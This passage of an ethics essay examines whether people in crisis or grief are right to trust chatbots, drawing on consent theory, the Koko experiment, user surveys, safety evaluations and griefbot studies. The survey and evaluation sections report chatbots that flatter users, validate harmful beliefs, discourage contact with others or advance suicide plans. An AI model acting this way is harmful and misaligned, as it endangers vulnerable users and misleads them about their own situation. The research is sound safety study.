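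The sceptic can reply that trust isn't what makes the influence legitimate. The father may take his daughter's hand even if she distrusts him at that moment, and paramedics treat unconscious people, who can't trust anyone. Their authority comes from the other person's need and their own duties, and the paramedic's also comes from training and having to answer for mistakes.

This reply seems right, but it greatly limits what the sceptical argument rules out. If need can justify influence without considered trust, then the danger Daniel was in may be enough to justify a chatbot's urging him to phone his brother. The sceptic's conclusion would still be true, but it would not apply to the advice that matters most in a crisis. It would mainly rule out treating his trust as permission for other things. A paramedic, for example, may not treat a terrified patient's trust as permission to sell him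 insurance, though that trust does give her a further reason to be honest with him.

Chwang would justify emergency interventions differently. He borrows John Stuart Mill's example of an official who seizes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge because there is no time to warn him. Chwang argues that the official may do so, without appealing to paternalism, because he can reasonably expect the man to consent afterwards. He hopes to justify some medical research in emergencies on the same grounds. Applied to a chatbot, this justification would depend on whether its developer could reasonably expect users not to mind later. That is a fair expectation when the chatbot urges Daniel to phone his brother, but much less reasonable when it encourages him to come back every evening.

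Old friendships are harder for the sceptic to explain. A woman who has trusted a friend since school may never have considered whether she should, yet the friend is allowed to tell her that she is drinking too much when a colleague is not. No emergency or professional duty explains the difference, so the trust itself seems to give the friend some licence. The obvious fix is to require only that a person *would* stand by her trust if she reflected on it knowing the relevant facts. This makes the premise more plausible, but also easier for distressed people to satisfy, since they need not have reflected on their trust at the time.

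### How far distress disqualifies a judgement

The premise about acute distress concerns trust that forms during it, but much of the trust people bring to a chatbot in a crisis formed earlier. Daniel's trust followed two years of good tenders, so it may have been a considered judgement about tenders. When he extended it to the question of whether to stay alive, he was relying on a judgement he had made about something else. The fact that trust formed in calm therefore doesn't show that relying on the chatbot in a crisis is considered judgement.

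There is fairly good evidence that stress makes careful thinking harder, but much weaker evidence that distressed people are gullible in general. Another reason to doubt that trust formed in distress is considered judgement is what the economist George Loewenstein calls the hot–cold empathy gap. People in a "hot" state, such as fear, pain or craving, underestimate how much the state is affecting them and so overestimate how stable their current preferences are. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be certain that she will always feel this way and always prefer telling the chatbot to telling her sister. This is a good reason not to treat what she wants during the crisis as her settled view.

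People in a calm, "cold" state also underestimate how much a hot state will change what they want. They make the same mistake about others, which is one reason health care providers undertreat pain. A woman who says over lunch that she would never confide in a chatbot may be wrong about what she would want when she is distressed at four in the morning. An observer who finds such trust foolish may likewise be underestimating how much distress would change what she wants.

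So calm is less neutral than Rawls's conditions suggest. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls had also required a competent moral judge to have "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests involved, gained by living through them or by careful imagination. Someone who has never been desperate might meet every condition about calm and impartiality and still lack this knowledge. Some time later, Daniel will probably be the best judge of whether he was right to trust the chatbot, if he can still remember what the night was like.

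Doctors and lawyers face a practical version of this problem when they decide whether to respect the choice of a person whose mind is troubled. According to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, most jurisdictions presume that adults can make their own decisions unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as the effects of a mental disorder. Decision-making capacity is broadly agreed to consist of four abilities: understanding the relevant information, reasoning about it, appreciating one's situation and the consequences, and communicating a choice. The requirements rise with the complexity, severity and permanence of the intervention.

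A person may have the capacity to make one decision but not another. *Ireland's Mental Health Bill 2024* sets out a procedure under which, if a patient admitted against her will has the capacity to decide about treatment, psychiatrists may treat her only with her consent. She can therefore be kept in hospital and still decide whether to take a drug.

Many people who are very unwell keep the capacity to make decisions. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* found that up to three quarters of psychiatric patients, including some with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, may be able to make medical decisions about their illness, although the underlying studies used different methods and mostly took place in hospitals. British research reviewed in *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* found that about 40%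 of people newly admitted to acute psychiatric wards had this capacity. These patients were deciding about treatment, which is different from deciding whether to confide in a chatbot. But if about 40% of newly admitted patients could still make treatment decisions, it is hard to argue that acute distress always destroys judgement.

However, capacity is a lower standard than considered judgement. It determines whether other people must respect a choice, and a person can understand, reason, choose and still regret the choice the next day. The evidence on capacity therefore shows that the premise isn't true of everyone in acute distress, but not that their trust is usually considered. A more defensible premise is that trust given in acute distress is often not considered, and that this matters more as the stakes rise.

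On that version, Daniel's trust might be enough to let a chatbot listen to him and offer advice that he can easily reverse, but it would not be enough to let the chatbot talk him out of taking his medication or into hiding his plans from his brother.

One of the four abilities is understanding the relevant information, which is possible only if someone has provided it. A doctor explains a treatment before asking for consent, but people who gradually start confiding in a chatbot mostly get no such explanation, a problem that has little to do with distress. It would help to know how they react when they do learn the facts.

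### The Koko experiment

Koko is a nonprofit peer-support service where people describe a problem and other users write back. In October 2022 it let helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, then edit the drafts, send them unchanged or reject them. Co-founder Rob Morris described the results in a January 2023 Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. Helpers used the feature for about 30,000 messages, which got significantly higher ratings than messages people wrote alone ($p < 0.001$), and response times halved to well under a minute. Koko still withdrew the feature. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," Morris wrote, because simulated empathy "feels weird, empty".

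In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. He told the reporter for Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that Koko had introduced users to the idea when they joined, and that the messages carried the words "written in collaboration with kokobot". By his account, users never went from liking the messages to feeling cheated when they found out about the AI, although the tweet was easy to read that way. Such a change would have been a clear example of trust that fails the test of full information. The ratings he reported compare messages written with and without AI, not the same users' opinions before and after a disclosure.

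If Morris's account is accurate, the experiment suggests the opposite, since people preferred the AI-assisted messages despite the label. But they may not have taken in the label. Morris himself said that they "could decide to read or not", and Koko promised "real people who truly get you" on its page on Discord, the chat platform it used. The helpers could also discard bad drafts, and people may have liked getting faster replies whatever they contained. A rating also measures how much someone liked a message, not how willing they were to be vulnerable to whoever wrote it.

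Morris, at least, knew the facts when he reacted. Over time he learned to recognise drafts that helpers had barely edited, and he found them "sterile". He also wrote in his thread that he had asked ChatGPT to act as if it cared about him, and had felt a little bad when it later replied that it couldn't, even though he had set up the pretence himself. Information can evidently change what a person thinks of a chatbot without removing all of the feeling, so a user's continued warmth towards one doesn't show that her trust would survive informed reflection.

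The dispute over consent was partly about what users knew. Morris argued that the experiment involved no deception and no personally identifiable information, and that a university would have classed it as exempt from the usual consent rules. Koko had no approval from an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people. Luke Stark, a media scholar whom Vice interviewed, objected to "the deception of potentially vulnerable people". In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the bioethicist Art Caplan found it somewhat murky whether users had known, and called the experiment highly unethical if they hadn't.

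The critics and Morris could both be partly right, because Koko may have told everyone about the AI without many users noticing. Most people who have used Koko's services are adolescents, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. John Torous, a psychiatrist who spoke to Gizmodo, thought a service for people in a vulnerable state should "overly disclose" what it is doing. That seems the right standard if the aim is informed trust, since a distressed teenager may learn very little from a short label.

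### Why later approval can mislead

Without good evidence of how people react to the facts, researchers could wait until people are calm and ask whether they are glad they trusted the chatbot, but the answers may depend on how things turned out. Psychiatry offers some support for asking later. Gareth Owen and colleagues asked patients what they thought of treatment they had received without consent. According to the summary in PsychiatryOnline's *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication*, patients who had regained full capacity were likely to approve, and those who hadn't were fairly likely not to. Perhaps the first group could see more clearly that they had needed treatment, but they had also got better and may have approved for that reason alone.

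Gratitude is also easy to mistake for consent. Chwang discusses a man who misses a flight because a gang knocks him out, and the plane later explodes. The man is glad he missed the plane, but he may still demand compensation. On Chwang's account, consenting afterwards means not minding what the other party did and giving up any claim against them. When Daniel says that the chatbot saved his life, he shows that he is glad to be alive. To learn whether he endorses how it treated him, someone would have to ask whether he minds particular things, such as staff being able to read about his brother.

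The conversations may have produced the approval. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may have become attached to it, and may defend it as she would a friend. Chwang accepts that consent has no force if it comes from brainwashing, which bypasses a person's reasoning. But he points out that parents instil the values by which their children later approve of their upbringing, so influence alone can't discredit approval. He leaves open exactly which kinds of influence do. One rough check is whether the person's approval would change if she learned something bad about the chatbot. If nothing she could learn would change it, her approval is mainly evidence of attachment.

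People can also approve of their trust in a chatbot one month and regret it the next. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gives most weight to the decision a person made when she was acting most voluntarily, which is usually one she made on a calm day. Chwang tests this idea with a creature that has enjoyed wearing a red hat all its life, but decides during its only five lucid minutes that the hat is demeaning and forbids anyone to let it wear the hat again. He isn't sure whether others should let it wear the hat. The same doubt arises about whether someone whose depression lifts for only a few days a year should decide on those days how a chatbot treats her the rest of the year.

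Later thanks also shouldn't cancel a refusal made at the time. Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that people can always revoke consent to the use of their bodies, and doubts that earlier or later consent can make up for a refusal. Chwang, who defends later consent, agrees that a refusal can outweigh it in something as intimate as sex. Confiding suicidal thoughts is a different kind of intimacy, but similar caution seems right. If Daniel asks a chatbot to stop probing into his marriage, and his life isn't in immediate danger, the chance that he will be grateful later is a poor reason to continue.

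Finally, the person may die before she can approve or object. Critics of later consent object that this leaves consent to luck, because lightning might strike a man before he can agree that the official was right to seize him. Chwang answers that bad luck can upset prior consent too. Someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation she refused, and the surgeon might then operate in good faith. If we judge the surgeon by what he could reasonably expect, we should judge the official the same way.

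This answer works for lightning, which strikes people whether or not an official has seized them. Suicide is different because the conversation under review may have contributed to the death. If it did, the missing answers are the ones most likely to be unfavourable. Suppose that 1,000 people confide in a chatbot during a crisis. A year later, 600 of them answer a survey and 540 approve, while 390 don't reply and ten have died. The company could truthfully report that 90% of respondents approved, although only 54% of the people who confided in its chatbot had said so. The 90% would be the same whether the chatbot had contributed to all ten deaths or to none.

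## Suicidal crisis: what users want and how chatbots respond

Surveys have gaps, but they are still the most direct evidence of what suicidal people want from a chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support in the past year. In that time, all of them had also experienced at least one of the following: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, a psychiatric emergency or symptoms of a diagnosed mental health condition. Just over half (51.5%) reported suicidal thoughts, ranging from wishing not to wake up to thinking about killing themselves.

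The researchers used Reddit to work out what to ask in a survey. They collected about 3.3 million posts from 33 communities and used software to pick out 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. They then read 230 posts closely and drew up a list of 27 themes. Three coders often disagreed about which theme a passage belonged to (their agreement was 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the themes are more useful as a source of survey questions than as a measure of how common each one is.

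### Why people in crisis choose a chatbot

Lack of professional care doesn't explain most of this use. In the survey, 71.3% of participants were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. They could select several reasons for turning to AI:

| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
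| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The list offered more reasons involving other people than reasons involving access, which may have skewed the totals. Still, many participants had someone to talk to and kept quiet to protect that person. One participant had a concrete reason to fear telling a professional, because she cared for a husband with Alzheimer's and nobody else could have looked after him if she had gone into hospital.

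These people trust a chatbot partly because it can't worry about them and they assume it won't have them admitted to hospital. In Baier's terms, they entrust it with knowledge of their affairs because they don't expect it to start managing those affairs.

The fear of being a burden may be part of the illness. According to one influential theory, people become suicidal partly because they believe others would be better off without them. Varadarajan and colleagues also cite experiments by Zhao and Epley, in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good helping would make them feel. Those experiments didn't involve suicidal crises, and some families do respond badly. But people who always take their troubles to a chatbot have fewer chances to find out that a relative or friend would have been willing to help.

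For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. About a third feared being judged, about a third had nobody available at the time, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. In 40% of the accounts, trouble with another person had set off the crisis, often someone the respondent would normally have turned to. For one respondent, the trouble was with a boyfriend who was also their only support.

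Of the 53 respondents, 79% were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% said they did something constructive afterwards, such as using a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to a friend or relative. One called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" to the morning, when they could phone a therapist. However, only four respondents described turning to AI while actively suicidal. The study mostly covers other kinds of overwhelming distress, recalled by people who had come through it.

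### Similar benefits, higher costs

In the larger survey, 74.8% of participants found AI helpful often or very often, and 3.0% found it harmful that often. Participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more harm than the others, but no measure of benefit differed reliably between the two groups.

Among the drawbacks, the largest difference was in what Varadarajan and colleagues call harm-facilitating behavior, in which the chatbot encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Participants with suicidal thoughts scored 0.57 standard deviations higher on this measure. They also scored 0.47 higher on reliance (needing AI to cope and finding it hard to cut down) and 0.42 higher on harmful or destabilising experiences.

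About 44% of participants without active suicidal thoughts had encountered harm-facilitating behavior, compared with 67% of those with such thoughts and 19 of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Heavier use doesn't explain the difference, because exposure was unrelated to how often people used AI. People at greater risk may bring up more dangerous subjects, giving chatbots more chances to respond badly. Bad replies may also have made some of them worse. The survey can't separate these explanations, because participants answered all the questions at one time and from memory.

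Overall satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether suicidal users are right to trust a chatbot. How often it helps them stay safe is more relevant. Of the 107 participants who said that staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very or extremely important goal, 65 said AI helped them do so often or almost every time. This goal had the widest gap between how much people cared about it and how often AI helped.

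Participants rated honesty above warmth. On a five-point scale of importance, honesty about uncertainty and limitations averaged 4.46, openness about the limits of privacy 4.34, respectful pushback 4.21 and emotional warmth 3.99. Warmth ranked last of seven qualities, but participants still considered it very important. They seem to want a chatbot that is both warm and truthful, but 73.8% had encountered a chatbot that agreed with everything or told them what they wanted to hear. No other chatbot behavior was more strongly associated with bad outcomes, such as feeling worse or more alone.

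### What should follow a disclosure

The participants disagreed most about what a chatbot should do once someone says they are suicidal. Varadarajan and colleagues asked them to imagine a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and partly wants to act on them. Participants then ranked six possible responses from most to least appropriate.

Three of the six responses were to show standard crisis resources at once, to acknowledge the person before showing those resources, and to connect the person to a human immediately. The other three kept the conversation going. The chatbot could ask a few safety questions before giving tailored resources, ask what kind of help the person wanted while offering options, or keep talking and give resources only on request or when danger became clear.

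The researchers turned each ranking into an escalation score, where $\bar{r}$ is the average place a participant gave to each set of three:

$$\text{Score} = \bar{r}_{\text{conversation}} - \bar{r}_{\text{resources or handoff}}$$

First place counts as 1 and last as 6, so a positive score means people preferred resources or a handoff. The score can range from −3 to +3. It averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people who had such thoughts, and +0.07 among people with two or more markers of risk.

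The last figure, +0.07, means that the group at highest risk had almost no overall preference between the two sets of responses, not that it opposed getting help. The two averages always add up to 7, so both were about 3.5, as they would be if people had ranked the responses at random. Strong and opposite views within the group could also produce this result. In the full sample, people were divided over immediate connection to a human, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last.

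The escalation score also counts some good clinical practice as a preference against escalation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, describes VERA-MH, a safety test whose scoring guide requires a chatbot to ask at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when someone may be at risk. A participant who wanted the chatbot to ask safety questions and then give tailored resources would have been choosing something close to this practice, and that choice would have lowered her escalation score.

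People at higher risk might care less about escalation because distress impairs their judgement. Stress seems to make careful thinking harder, and a clinician whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed said suicidal people are often "simultaneously contemplating suicide while contemplating getting help". Someone in that state might prefer a reply that leaves both possibilities open. If impaired judgement explains the result, a chatbot should be cautious about following the preference.

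People at the highest risk might also know from experience what escalation involves. Someone who has spent a night in an emergency department, or has had police at the door, may have good reasons to want a conversation first. Varadarajan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided professional help because they feared involuntary hospitalisation or encounters with the police. If so, the people at highest risk are the best informed about escalation, and developers should find out what they fear.

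The survey gives somewhat more support to the second reading. Participants were paid to answer questions about what a chatbot should tell "someone", and the risk markers covered the past year, so many were probably not in crisis when they answered. But 43.1% reported serious distress in the past 30 days, so not all of them were calm. Participants who had received crisis care were not asked what it had been like. Another, simpler explanation is that someone already in treatment may know the helpline number and gain little from seeing it again.

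The comparison is between different people answering a hypothetical question, so it isn't evidence that a crisis changes anyone's mind. People in the highest-risk group may have felt the same way for years. To test for such a change, researchers would have to ask the same people when they were well and again during or soon after a crisis.

Standard referrals also seem to achieve little. None of Ajmani's 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline after talking to the AI, even when it had repeatedly suggested one. One respondent found the repetition frustrating and went to sleep. In the larger survey, 97.9% of people who had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support thought chatbots should make such suggestions. However, receiving one had no detectable association with contacting a professional.

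Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer did better, with about twice the odds of users contacting a trusted person. The association doesn't prove that the suggestion works, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned having one. But it gives developers a reason to test help with the awkward first step, such as choosing whom to contact and writing the message.

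### How chatbots respond in tests

Whether suicidal people are right to trust a chatbot depends on how it responds to them. Researchers cannot ethically put people in danger to study these responses, so most tests use simulated users.

For VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues had language models play people at various levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and a preview of Gemini 3. Clinicians at the mental health company Spring Health, where the researchers also work, rated the replies. The chatbots almost never missed signs of risk. But when clinicians rated whether a chatbot had confirmed the risk, 53% of their ratings marked it as potentially very harmful because it had not asked whether the user was suicidal or currently safe.

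*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps with general-purpose chatbots in a test called MIRROR-Eval. A language model played six characters, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68, at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, ten for every combination of character, stage and product configuration. Another model, GPT-5.4, flagged nine kinds of harmful chatbot behavior, such as validating a harmful belief, substituting for professional care or advancing a plan.

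The table gives the share of conversations with at least five harmful flags, and the average number of flags at each stage. The researchers tested Character.AI in three configurations, each with a different character.

| Product | Five or more flags | Average flags, suicidal thoughts | Average flags, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
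| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 2 | 2 |

(The averages are rounded, and some are sums of the published figures for each kind of behavior.)

The companion apps and Grok did worse when the simulated user had a suicide plan, which is when a real person would be in most danger. GPT-5.5 and Gemini improved. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the best products, still received at least one flag in 46.7% of its conversations. Most of GPT-5.5's flags at the earlier stage were for taking the place of human connection, which a lonely user might well experience as kindness.

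The cues that tend to win people's trust were poor signs of safety. When users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, companion apps often listened without judgement, at about 60% of the rate of general-purpose chatbots. But they referred users to crisis help in only 5.4% of those conversations, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but received five or more flags in nearly as many. The "Therapist" character, which had the most reassuring label, had the highest rate of all. A user who trusts a companion because it listens and seems to understand has very little evidence about how it will respond if she describes a plan.

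The exact counts are less certain than the broad pattern. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviors, but Liao and colleagues don't report comparing the judge model's flags with human ratings of the same conversations. Two of the six experts disagreed with the original definition of substituting for professional care, the behavior that increased most at the planning stage in companion apps. Without that behavior, Replika's average at that stage would still be about 12, so the gap doesn't depend on that one category. The judge model comes from the company that makes GPT-5.5, which could have helped GPT-5.5's score. The conversations took place in mid-2026, and companies change these products often.

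A chatbot can also fail by becoming less likely to invite conversation as a user discloses more risk. In Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors one after another, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. They annotated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. But it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of replies, and was about one-sixth as likely to do so after the seventh disclosure as after the first. Someone who had worked up the courage to mention a suicide attempt might feel rejected.

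The study covered one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of disclosure, so it doesn't show that chatbots in general withdraw. It also seems to conflict with the survey, in which people whose chatbots encouraged them to keep talking relied on AI more and were more likely to use it in place of human support. But continuing a conversation while someone is in danger is different from encouraging her to come back every night. A good listener might keep talking with her while helping her contact her sister.

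Purpose-built systems may do better. In a 2021 pilot trial in emergency departments, Dimeff and colleagues found that patients using Jaspr Health, a tablet app built around an established approach to suicide care, received more of the recommended care and were less agitated than patients without it. When Pichowicz and colleagues sent simulated crisis messages to 29 commercial chatbot apps in 2025, none responded adequately by their criteria. Clinical design may make a chatbot safe whatever model it runs on, but these studies don't establish that, because they measured different things and Jaspr Health's patients were already in hospital. Nobody has reported how Jaspr Health performs on the test given to the 29 apps.

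### What simulated users cannot show

Researchers can use simulated users to compare chatbots under the same conditions and to find dangerous replies in plausible situations. Such replies are enough to show that trust in some chatbots is misplaced. Good results are weaker evidence that trust is warranted, because a chatbot that responds well to six simulated users may respond badly to a seventh who talks differently.

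Clinicians in the VERA-MH study found the simulated users only partly convincing. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the users' realism at an average of 3.43 for how they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. The researchers had told the models playing the users how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious limitation because many real people hint at suicide without saying so.

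The clinicians also disagreed about what makes a good reply. When two of them disagreed, the most common pattern was that one called the response best practice and the other called it potentially very harmful. They were still fairly consistent overall (their agreement was 0.77, against 0.48 for the coders of the Reddit posts), and an AI judge matched their majority view about equally well, but matching that view does not settle such disputes.

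Simulations also leave out users' trust in the chatbot. A model playing a widow hasn't had months of helpful conversations with the chatbot or rewritten its instructions to make it more agreeable. Each MIRROR-Eval character followed a profile that included a path of escalating crisis, so the character might have become more desperate whatever the chatbot wrote. A real person might have calmed down, phoned someone or closed the app.

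Finally, the percentages don't measure rates of harm among users. The 85% figure for the "Best Friend" character comes from simulated conversations that the researchers designed to involve a suicidal crisis. It doesn't measure how many people have such conversations or what happens to them afterwards. Several lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to suicides, but they can't establish the rate of harm either.

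### The Therabot trial

Clinical trials can measure what happens to real people, but so far they have mostly studied people at lower risk. The best-known trial of a generative chatbot for mental health tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built using dialogues that experts wrote in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their co-authors assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list.

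After four and eight weeks, symptoms had improved more among people with access to Therabot than among people on the waiting list. Those who used it spent an average of about six hours with it. The trial did not compare Therabot with another treatment, so some of the improvement may have come from daily prompts or from the feeling of finally getting help.

The trial also measured therapeutic alliance, the bond and sense of shared purpose between a client and a therapist. The average score was 3.59, which Heinz and colleagues found similar to scores from ordinary outpatient therapy. The standard deviation was 1.27, so some users rated their alliance with Therabot much higher than others did. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) also reports that participants felt they could trust Therabot about as much as a professional. But no group in the trial saw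 a human therapist, so the comparison of alliance scores relies on other research.

The alliance score shows that people can come to trust a chatbot much as they trust a therapist, but it doesn't measure whether that trust is warranted. The trial's symptom results are better evidence that it was, at least for the problems the trial treated.

The Therabot trial's results are much weaker evidence about suicidal crisis. Varadarajan and colleagues note that trials like this one tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions. Even the eating disorder group consisted of people at elevated risk who did not have an established disorder, according to *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*. The Therabot team cautioned that existing companion chatbots had not been trained or evaluated to treat symptoms of clinical severity, in a passage quoted in Psychiatric News'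 *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

Staff also supervised Therabot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate chatbot responses, including medical advice. The trial therefore tested the chatbot together with human supervision, which may be part of the reason it deserved its users' trust. Someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about a suicide plan can't assume that a person will step in.

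## Bereavement and chatbots that imitate the dead

A widow who tells ChatGPT about her husband's death and her poor sleep trusts it much as any other distressed user would. If she instead talks to a griefbot, a chatbot made to imitate a particular person who has died, she may trust it partly because of who it imitates.

Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, interviewed ten mourners about their use of chatbots, including some that imitated the dead and some that didn't. One widower set up Replika as a girlfriend, without making it imitate his wife, and believed it had saved his life when he was close to suicide. A woman whose father had died two months earlier made a chatbot that imitated him. She said it helped her find answers in a way that talking to friends and family couldn't. Both were looking for comfort, but only the woman was drawing on a relationship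 that predated the chatbot.

In a survey covered by Beauchemin (2026) in *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’*, most Canadians said they would not use a griefbot after losing a partner.

### How a griefbot is made

Some products mostly play back what a person recorded while alive. HereAfter AI, for example, lets relatives ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. Most newer griefbots use a language model to write fresh replies. The maker gives the model a description of the dead person and perhaps samples of their writing, and the model produces words likely to follow from that material. Startups build such simulations from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Someone with the right skills can also train a model on a dead person's messages, as one of Xygkou's participants, a software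 engineer, did with his father's.

Mourners can simulate a dead person without a specialised service. For *Remember You* (2026), Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation of someone dead for at least a month. Twenty of them had used a general-purpose chatbot such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT by telling it whom to imitate.

The description never covers a whole life, so the model fills the gaps with patterns learned from other people's writing. Mourners also shape the result. One of Li and Lan's participants left out anything that might shame the family. Another corrected her bot by telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She admitted she was gradually forgetting her father's stubborn and stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. A griefbot therefore reflects one relative's view of the dead person, plus the model's additions,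 more than it reproduces that person.

### Joshua Barbeau and Project December

In September 2020, Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer living near Toronto, made one of the best-known griefbots, which imitated his fiancée, Jessica Pereira. She had died of liver disease eight years earlier, aged 23. The journalist Jason Fagone told their story in the San Francisco Chronicle in 2021, after interviewing Barbeau 10 or 12 times and checking his transcripts against the chatbot website's records. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* reprints the story with Fagone's comments.

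Barbeau paid $5 for an account on Project December, a website that the game designer Jason Rohrer had built on GPT-3. To make a character, he needed only a name, a sample of its speech and a short description. He took about a minute to choose some of Pereira's old messages and an hour to write the description, which said that she loved him very much and that he would be talking to her ghost. He started confiding in the bot within 15 minutes and was in tears after a few hours.

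Rohrer had made every bot expire to limit his costs, and according to Nieman Storyboard, the first night used up almost half of this one's life. Barbeau could not easily replace it. Rohrer had chosen a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model pick less likely words more often, so a second bot made from the same text might have turned out angry or cold. Barbeau therefore rationed the first one, using it briefly on Pereira's birthday and again after a quarrel with friends. By March 2021 he felt calmer and less guilty about having outlived her, and on most days he didn't need the bot. He ended that month's conversation after about 20 minutes, with some of the bot's life left.

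The bot made many mistakes, such as calling Pereira's sister "our daughter" and inventing nicknames she had never had. Barbeau forgave these errors because Pereira had been confused in the last stage of her illness, so they reminded him of her. One of Li and Lan's participants attributed his bot's forgetfulness to his uncle's age. Errors can therefore make a bot seem more like the person it imitates, although they broke the illusion for some other participants.

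This is one man's account, and other things may have helped him recover. Fagone believed him, but suggested that he might have been unknowingly prompting the bot to say what he wanted to hear. This is quite likely, since Barbeau had told the bot in the description that Pereira loved him. Its affection gave him no new evidence about her feelings. But he already had good evidence, and her mother told Fagone that the couple had been happy together. The bot may have helped him feel what he had long had reason to believe.

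Barbeau relied on the bot's likeness to Pereira because he thought some of her real voice came through. He later said the bot was "based on her", according to the story's second chapter on Nieman Storyboard. He also trusted Rohrer, whose site kept some of the conversation, though Rohrer normally chose not to look at it. He seems to have trusted Pereira through the bot as well, since its advice to relax and be happy mattered to him because it sounded like hers. He could have been right about either Pereira or Rohrer and wrong about the other.

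### What mourners report

Interview studies mostly describe griefbots as helpful. Several of Xygkou's participants used one to deal with unfinished business, such as a missed goodbye or a difficult relationship. One man had never been close to his father and wanted to hear what his father might have said in a more open conversation. He found this "strangely therapeutic", though he knew it was a simulation. A participant in Li and Lan's study felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said that talking to the bot felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her, but that she knew this wasn't real.

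Most of these mourners don't seem to have wanted a permanent replacement. Xygkou told Undark (2024) that the majority of her participants had talked to their chatbots for less than a year, mostly to get through the first and worst stage of grief. Of the four who had customised a chatbot to imitate the dead person, three had used it for about three weeks to seven months. The fourth, the software engineer, had kept his going for five years, mainly so that his daughters could get to know their grandfather. He sometimes had to explain what it meant.

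In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) watched 16 bereaved people try two griefbots for about 20 minutes each. A researcher relayed messages between the participants and GPT-4 and lightly edited the replies. One griefbot spoke as the dead person ("I remember"), and the other spoke about them in the third person ("She loved"). Participants generally cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether its facts were correct. One man's bot got his stepfather's background right but greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation.

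Whether the chatbot referred to the dead person as "I" or "she" mattered less than the researchers had expected. Several participants started calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as someone else. Many mourners will apparently address a chatbot as the dead person even if its designer chose the third person to remind them that it is not.

Some participants worried about dependence, usually in someone else. One thought her brother, who kept asking why the death had happened, might become addicted to looking for an answer. Participants may underestimate their own risk, or they may know which relative is struggling most.

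These studies provide little evidence of how often griefbots cause harm. They recruited people, often through online communities, who were willing to use one, and they had no comparison group. Manning's participants had a single session. Someone who found a griefbot unbearable after a day would not have qualified for Li and Lan's study.

### Whether a lasting tie is healthy

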